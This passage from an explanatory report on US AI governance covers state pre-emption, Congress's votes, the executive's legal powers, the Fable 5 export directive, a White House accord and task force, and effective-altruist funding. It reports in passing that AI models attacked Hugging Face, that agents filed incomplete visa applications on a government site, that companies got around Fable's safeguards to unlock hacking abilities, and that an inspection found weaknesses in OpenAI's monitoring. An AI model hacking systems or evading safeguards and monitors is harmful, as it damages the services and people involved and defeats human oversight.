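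Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order cannot do this by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law. But it can pressure states without doing either. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). In Utah, a bill to make developers publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to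 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a compromise draft that combined federal rules with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, which followed, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of recent state laws on frontier AI. On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Lawyers call this floor pre-emption, because the federal law becomes a minimum. Obernolte has not yet agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

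Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, makes a fair case for a single standard. States may define an AI product differently, and small firms find it hardest to comply with many sets of rules. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

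Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objects to even a three-year freeze on state laws, calling that "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His division of labour is sensible, since Utah can do little about a model that runs in Virginia, but it assumes that Congress will regulate the risks left to it. If Congress stopped the states and then failed to pass its own rules, the companies would decide by default. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that danger but would probably produce lawsuits, because two laws can differ without one being clearly more protective. A state might demand faster incident reports but fewer audits.

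### The votes in the new Congress

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate, and at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, where three seats were unsettled at the start of December. If every member votes and all the Democrats support a bill, they need the following additional votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
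|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of 173 (18%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |

The Senate is therefore the harder chamber in which to override a veto, although it is fewer votes short. Senators have reached two-thirds majorities on AI before, in the 99 to 1 vote and in November 2026, when they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. But neither vote put safety duties on frontier developers, and a Republican who votes for a bill may still refuse to override a Republican president. Wiblin thinks there may be large majorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches, but he doubts there is one for slowing AI development, which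 he considers necessary.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on frontier safety but says the scope and timing of those laws are uncertain under divided government. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, is closer to what could pass.

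Congress can also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, above all the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties have supported adding chip export limits to the fiscal 2027 bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Trump could still veto the bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days. The House voted 322 to 87, and 273 votes would have been enough because an override needs two-thirds of the members voting.

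This method gives up some of the advantages of deciding in a legislature. Party leaders settle the final text of a defence bill late in the year, and most members have to accept or reject thousands of pages at once. Supporters of any policy can also use the method. The moratorium on state laws was in a budget bill for the same reason, and only a Senate amendment stopped it from passing with little debate.

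The new majorities will need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature to hold hearings. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon company executives and ask them under oath which models they are training and which safety tests they have not published. Wiblin would also use Senate confirmations to question nominees who will handle AI, and would seek more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing models, though that funding would need the president's signature.

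## What is gained and risked when the executive decides?

A president can act on an AI emergency while Congress is still arranging a hearing, and people who want the executive to decide about AI usually cite this speed first. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter late in the afternoon on Friday, 12 June 2026, and that the company had switched off two of its models worldwide by midnight.

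They also argue that the executive has the best intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is far more likely than a senator or an engineer to know that a rival state is trying to steal a model. Responsibility also rests with one elected person, the president, who can overrule or dismiss officials and whom voters can blame, though blame matters less in a second term because the president cannot run again. Only the executive can negotiate with other countries. The Senate votes on treaties, but an offer to China to limit AI training would have to come from the president, as the Baruch Plan did in 1946.

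### The legal tools

A president needs a legal basis for an order to a company, and Congress has passed no law that grants one for frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI examined whether older statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models. It concluded that they could not, but that some could support parts of one.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has since let four of its seven parts lapse. Title I lets officials put a priority rating on a contract, so that the company must fill that order before its ordinary ones. They did this in the pandemic to get masks and ventilators. Title I also appears to let the president allocate materials and facilities, though no president has used that power since the Cold War. Title III provides loans and subsidies. Title VII lets the government demand information from companies, and gives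 companies that make a voluntary agreement with the president's approval a defence against antitrust suits. The Act must be renewed regularly, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. Hegseth still threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

Export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, including software and technical data, that companies need a licence to send to some or all countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without waiting for a public rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*,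 officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Procurement gives the government the leverage of a large customer. Agencies can write conditions into their contracts, as the Pentagon did with "any lawful use", and companies have to accept them to get the business. The government has no such leverage over companies that don't sell to it.

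Emergency powers fit AI poorly, even though they sound the most sweeping. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Congress barred the use of this Act against "informational materials", and that a model's answers might qualify. The Act is also hard to apply to an American company training a model in an American data centre, because it is meant for foreign threats.

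### Could a president stop a training run?

Suppose a president ordered OpenAI to halt a training run. If the company sued, the judge would almost certainly turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson, who voted with the majority, added an opinion that courts still use as a test. He divided presidential acts into three categories:

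- When Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory.
- When the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

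Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes and had chosen in 1947 not to include seizure among them.

The president's lawyers would try to place the order to OpenAI in the first category by citing the Defense Production Act. The Institute for Law & AI says the government could use the Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or to order a company that failed them to put other work first. The institute calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive. Presidents have used the Act to make companies produce more, and a halt would do the opposite. Truman had a stronger version of the Act, with a power to requisition property, but his lawyers told the court that using that power was too cumbersome for the crisis. It has since lapsed, along with other parts of the Act.

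Export law would help only a little. The Commerce Department could require OpenAI to get a licence before its foreign employees worked with the model's weights. This would slow the training run, because many AI researchers are foreign, but the American staff could continue.

Without a statute behind it, the order would probably fall into the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president the power to act. A judge would be reluctant to lift an order against a model that was already attacking hospitals, but much more willing to lift one based on a forecast.

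The bills now in Congress could move the order into either of the other categories. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, a shutdown order that met its conditions would have Congress's full authority. If Congress voted that power down, OpenAI could compare itself to the steel companies. The FRONTIER Act would grant such a power but limit it by requiring a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who skipped the finding would risk moving the order from the strongest category to the weakest.

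The Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but only after eight weeks. Even an illegal order could therefore delay a training run for longer than either of OpenAI's own pauses in 2026.

### Biden's order and its end

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 to make companies building the most powerful models report to the government. They had to describe their training, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department was demanding these reports.

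Commerce had previously used this power mostly for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Republican politicians and some industry groups objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI found the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but agreed that an open-ended duty to report in peacetime was unusual.

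Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026), less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In May 2025 his Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing another Biden measure, the AI diffusion rule, which had put export controls on the weights of some models.

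### The testing order of June 2026

The administration changed course after companies built models that were very good at hacking. It drafted an order on testing them before release. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the administration abruptly postponed a late-May signing to which it had already invited AI executives. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

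Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. All of this is voluntary for developers.

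Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets a secret threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on that threshold. The secrecy has a justification, since a published test might end up in a model's training data. The order's narrow scope is harder to defend. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be "covered" if it was poor at hacking. The 30 days also come just before release, so the government would learn nothing about a model that a company only used internally, like one of those that attacked Hugging Face.

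Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Conner noted that the administration had still not published it by mid-October. The executive can stop something within hours, but it has been much slower to build a procedure companies could follow.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Section 3(c) of the June order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement is legally compatible with the order, because section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves powers that agencies already have by statute. But a developer who had read the order as a promise not to require licences would have been misled. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*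 (2026) calls Commerce's directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI coordinator until March, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

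Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. According to the company, the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described only a narrow technique, asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any special technique. It added that the US government and Britain's testing institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If so, the government had seen the model in advance and then forced it offline because of something a private company found later. Officials may still have been right, since new attacks often appear after a release, but the case shows that a month of early access can guarantee little.

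The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, yet it restricted every foreign national, including those living in America. It also had to treat use of Fable 5 as an export, although users receive the model's answers but never its weights, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Its best argument would be that a rival could use distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument, because Commerce's deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

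In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds Commerce's authority for the directive plausible but the facts unclear. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. House members evidently doubted that Commerce already had this power, so the department acted on a question that Congress was still considering. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with much less reason to rule on it.

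By then Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models, according to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The promises may be sensible, but officials got them in private from a company whose newest products they had taken off the market, and no other developer has to keep them.

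In the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Compliance was officially voluntary, but after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI can hardly have felt free to refuse.

If Sacks was right about the danger, losing the models for 18 days was a small loss. If Anthropic was right, the government cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a weakness that competing products shared. No hearing or independent test established who was right. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, so it was hard to rule out a grudge as the motive. Anthropic does not object to the power itself, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process for using it.

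Export controls also affect some developers more than others. The R Street Institute argues that they work only where there are physical chokepoints. The directive worked against Anthropic because the company kept its model on its own servers, which served as a chokepoint. It might have failed against a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, because there would be no chokepoint and freely available software is mostly outside the export rules.

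### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration had gone back to persuasion. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name he now prefers for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

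This goes further than the June order in one respect, since it covers training as well as release. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the companies made them voluntarily, and turning them into law might make sense only "over time". Presidents of both parties have found it easier to get voluntary commitments than legislation. Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023.

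The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is legally risky for competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under antitrust law over alleged coordination to slow development. The president could offer the companies some protection through the part of the Defense Production Act that covers approved voluntary agreements. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such an agreement could even include a pause or a limit on the growth of training runs. This protection would be more useful than a ceremony because only the government can give it.

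On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

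The White House released little about the force's task, but journalists obtained its charter. The members are to study AI's risks to cybersecurity, civil liberties, biosecurity and the water supply, as well as the danger of too much regulation. They will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Their report is due after 120 days, on 1 February 2027. Wiles can then extend the force or hand its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting.

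The members have more political rank than technical knowledge. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and wants to borrow ideas from financial regulation, where companies report problems to a supervisor. That is a reasonable model for incident reports. Michael and Kupor are less obviously neutral, because Michael wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and Kupor was a partner at a16z, whose founders help fund Leading the Future.

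Responsibility is still widely spread, even though the force was supposed to put someone in charge. The NSA designates models, Commerce controls exports, and the Justice Department has its own task force. That task force is to coordinate AI prosecutions and advise on legislation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A voter who thought the government had mishandled a model could blame the president, but would struggle to find out which official had made the mistake.

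### What lasted and what bound anyone

| Executive measure | Binding on developers? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes, a duty to report | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Biden's AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Yes in design, for exports of some model weights | Trump's Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| Trump's testing order, June 2026 | No | Framework still unpublished in mid-October |
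| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | Yes, on Anthropic alone | Commerce lifted it after 18 days |
| The Accord, September 2026 | No | Clayton wants to build on it |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No | Report due in February 2027 |

Of these six measures, only Biden's two and the Fable 5 directive were meant to bind a developer, and none of the three is still in force. Biden's ended because a new president took office. The directive ended under the president who had issued it, so an executive policy can end without a change of president. Within two years, the Trump administration removed a duty to report, imposed a new licence requirement on one company and then settled on self-policing.

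Congress gave the executive a lasting power to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but little guidance on how to use it. The limits outlasted Biden's presidency, but officials still decide how strictly to apply them, as the Commerce Department's approvals of sales to Chinese buyers showed.

### The government's testers

The best-known government body for testing frontier models is part of Britain's executive. Britain founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The US executive set up its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) soon after Britain did, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

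The two institutes show that a government can acquire real expertise. AISI recruited senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's own engineers had missed them, although they knew the product far better. According to OpenAI, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take over a user's session, and the company fixed them within one business day.

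But neither institute can demand access to a model or forbid its release. Like METR, they depend on developers to invite them. A developer can also cite their work to reassure the public, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5. A bad result has consequences only if the company or someone with legal power acts on it.

The American institute also has a small part in the June order. The framework's designers must consult NIST's director, among other officials, and BGR notes that the May draft lacked even this role for the Commerce Department. The NSA makes the decision instead. It is probably the better judge of a cyberattack, but it has less experience explaining its findings to the public, and foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. A civilian institute could publish most of its methods and leave the secret tests to the NSA.

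Salaries are one obstacle to hiring good testers, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that executive agencies can already use the Defense Production Act to hire experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them more.

### The argument over binding rules

The administration argues that binding rules would slow American companies while China caught up. In the June order, Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he ranks outpacing China and keeping AI's economic gains above public worries about safety. He also says the companies understand that they have to police themselves.

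A better argument for the voluntary approach is that the government needs information companies have about their models, and companies may share it more frankly with officials who cannot fine them. Clayton told an interviewer that he wanted a "candid and comprehensive" exchange that would keep the government informed without holding companies back. A voluntary arrangement is also easier to correct when the technology changes.

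But companies also have to be frank when the news is bad. A company that has missed warning signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, has good commercial reasons to delay telling anyone. Clayton seems to see the problem. In October, after reports that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, he said that people want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that his force is considering whether to require reports of such incidents.

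Democrats reply that a task force is no substitute for a law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, said the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Both have a partisan interest in saying so, but the fate of Biden's order supports Trahan's point about durability. A hostile president could still understaff the agency responsible for a statute or enforce it only against companies that had angered the White House, but courts would at least have a law to enforce.

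Clayton could probably require incident reports without Congress. The obvious legal basis is the section of the Defense Production Act that Biden used in 2023, though Republicans attacked his use of it as an abuse of the law. The next president could cancel the requirement as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's.

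## How do effective-altruist funders influence AI decisions?

Effective-altruist funders have no legal power over AI, so they fund research, policy advice, staff and campaigns that people with authority might use. But people from or close to the movement have held formal power at two frontier developers, first as directors of OpenAI and later as members of the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board.

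### Who counts?

Coefficient Giving is the clearest example of an effective-altruist (EA) funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and the EA community is one of the causes it supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a less clear example because its main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is closer to rationalism, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the two movements share many members and ideas, including the belief that preventing human extinction should be a top priority.

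Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, but he has close connections to it. He once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, recalls a car trip when he and Amodei were students and discussed which charitable causes could do the most good, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

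That conversation could have taken place at any EA meeting, but having such friends and interests doesn't make somebody a member. The label is also politically damaging. Many people in the Trump administration think the movement spreads exaggerated fears about AI, and Hegseth used the label as an accusation when he excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. Amodei would therefore have a reason to refuse it even if it fitted. It is more useful to ask what a donor funds and how the donor chooses, but Anthropic's founders have yet to make most of those decisions.

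### How much money is there?

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV republished. AI accounts for a minority of this. Stephen McAleese reviewed the foundation's grants in 2023 and estimated that about $336 million, or 12% of its giving up to then, had gone to AI safety. The foundation has made many more AI grants since.

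| Source | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $8 billion since 2014 | All causes, AI among them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Mostly AI and other catastrophic risks |
| FTX Future Fund | About $160 million promised in 2022 | AI, pandemics and other long-term risks |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion pledged, at the flotation price | Largely undecided |
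| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, or about $75 billion at the flotation valuation | Charities, and possibly people whom AI has harmed |

Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, could lead to donations that far exceed all earlier giving. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds between 241 and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the flotation price each stake was worth about $20 billion, so each founder would keep roughly $4 billion. If a tenth of the pledged money went to AI safety and policy, that would be more than Coefficient Giving has reportedly spent on all its causes.

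How much Anthropic's co-founders and employees will donate, and to which causes, is uncertain. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money may also go to causes unrelated to AI or typical effective-altruist giving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one co-founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects his organisation to grow but not to dominate.

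The new money would also tie AI safety work more closely to one company's share price. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. A research group that depended on gifts of Anthropic shares would likewise have a financial interest in the company's success, even when it had to criticise the company.

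Industry spends heavily too, but the reported sums are a poor measure of which side has more influence. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying and OpenAI about $1.8 million. EA funders' AI grants exceeded OpenAI's figure, but most of them paid for research and training, which no company would report as lobbying. Companies' lobbying reports also leave out their advertising, their research, most of their policy staff's work, and election spending by their executives and investors.

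### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he went into finance to make a fortune and give it away. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million within a year on AI, pandemics and other dangers to humanity's long-term future. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, advised the fund. By September it had promised about $160 million.

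FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's entire staff resigned and warned recipients that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Organisations that had hired people counting on a grant had to find other money, and some that had already been paid worried that FTX's creditors would want the money back. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, decided to return $1.25 million. In 2024, Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

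Sam Bankman-Fried's largest stake in AI was FTX's investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. FTX's administrators sold the shares two years later for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

The episode showed that recipients are poorly placed to check a donor, since they could judge whether the fund chose good projects but could not audit the exchange that paid for them. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That has been difficult in AI because the exchange's collapse removed Coefficient Giving's biggest rival.

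### What have the grants changed?

To show that an effective-altruist funder influenced a decision about AI, one needs evidence that somebody with authority used the work it funded, and some reason to think that person would otherwise have decided differently. Grant records can prove only that a payment took place. Press reports on EA money often show that several organisations share a funder and leave readers to infer that the funder directs them.

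Model testing comes closest to meeting that standard. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, where it tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in 2023. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research inspected OpenAI's monitoring and found weaknesses that the company then said it had patched. OpenAI would presumably have fixed these weaknesses sooner if it had known about them, so the inspection probably made a difference.

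It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to EA funders. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood more than $20 million in its early years. But METR's best-known large gift, of about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED, with no particular attachment to effective altruism. Neither Redwood nor METR could have inspected anything if OpenAI had refused them access.

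RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s, is the most disputed example. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the order's requirement for developers to report on their most powerful models resembled RAND's recommendations. This is evidence of influence because it connects a funded institute to a particular rule.

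But it doesn't show that the grant produced the rule. RAND gets most of its income from the federal government, and officials had asked for its advice. Its chief executive at the time, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022 and had warned about advanced AI for years. Officials might well have consulted him without the money, though he would have had fewer researchers to help him answer. The effect also ended when Trump revoked the order.

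Other grants help pay for policy staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped fund from its start in 2022, trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays their salaries while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. In October 2023, Politico described Horizon fellows in the offices of senators who were working on AI bills. Members of Congress have few staff of their own, so they welcome experts they don't have to pay.

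The placement of fellows funded by effective altruists is well documented, but their effect on legislation is not. Fellows can suggest clauses and choose which studies a senator reads, but the senator decides whether to use them. Companies also fund fellows, so any influence this brings is not limited to effective altruists. Politico found in 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

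The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, also funded by Coefficient Giving, places reporters in newsrooms and pays part of the cost. It says its donors have no control over what the reporters write. Crozier (2026) reports in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. The word "allies" is ambiguous. Anthropic, its investors and a foundation whose donors once held its shares can have different aims, so a payment from one shouldn't be attributed to all of them. Readers should know who pays a reporter, but showing that the money changed the coverage would require comparing the funded reporters' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat, or finding an editor who gave in to a donor.

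Encode, a group that students founded in 2020, has had a more visible effect. In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. Encode co-sponsored the vetoed SB 1047 and then SB 53, which became law. Its part in SB 53 is documented, but its donors have included the Omidyar Network, an eBay founder's foundation that most people would not call an EA funder. OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk, who was suing it, was backing Encode. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode for evidence of links to Musk, and Encode denied that he had funded it.

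### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, and as part of the arrangement Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, after his wife and her brother had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. By then she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped found with a $55 million grant.

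OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to increasing investors' profits. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without anyone else's approval, under an arrangement he had helped design. Microsoft, the main investor, had put in billions of dollars but had no board seat.

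On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

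Toner gave examples in 2024. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. He had also tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. In 2025 Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that he had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

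Altman was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many expected to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the laboratory elsewhere. The directors could legally have refused to bring Altman back, but the company might soon have had hardly any staff.

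They made their position worse by failing to explain themselves. An employee who had to choose between a popular chief executive and a one-line accusation had little reason to side with the board. Sutskever then changed his mind and signed the staff's letter. He, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. (TIME counts three directors behind the dismissal, apparently leaving Sutskever out.)

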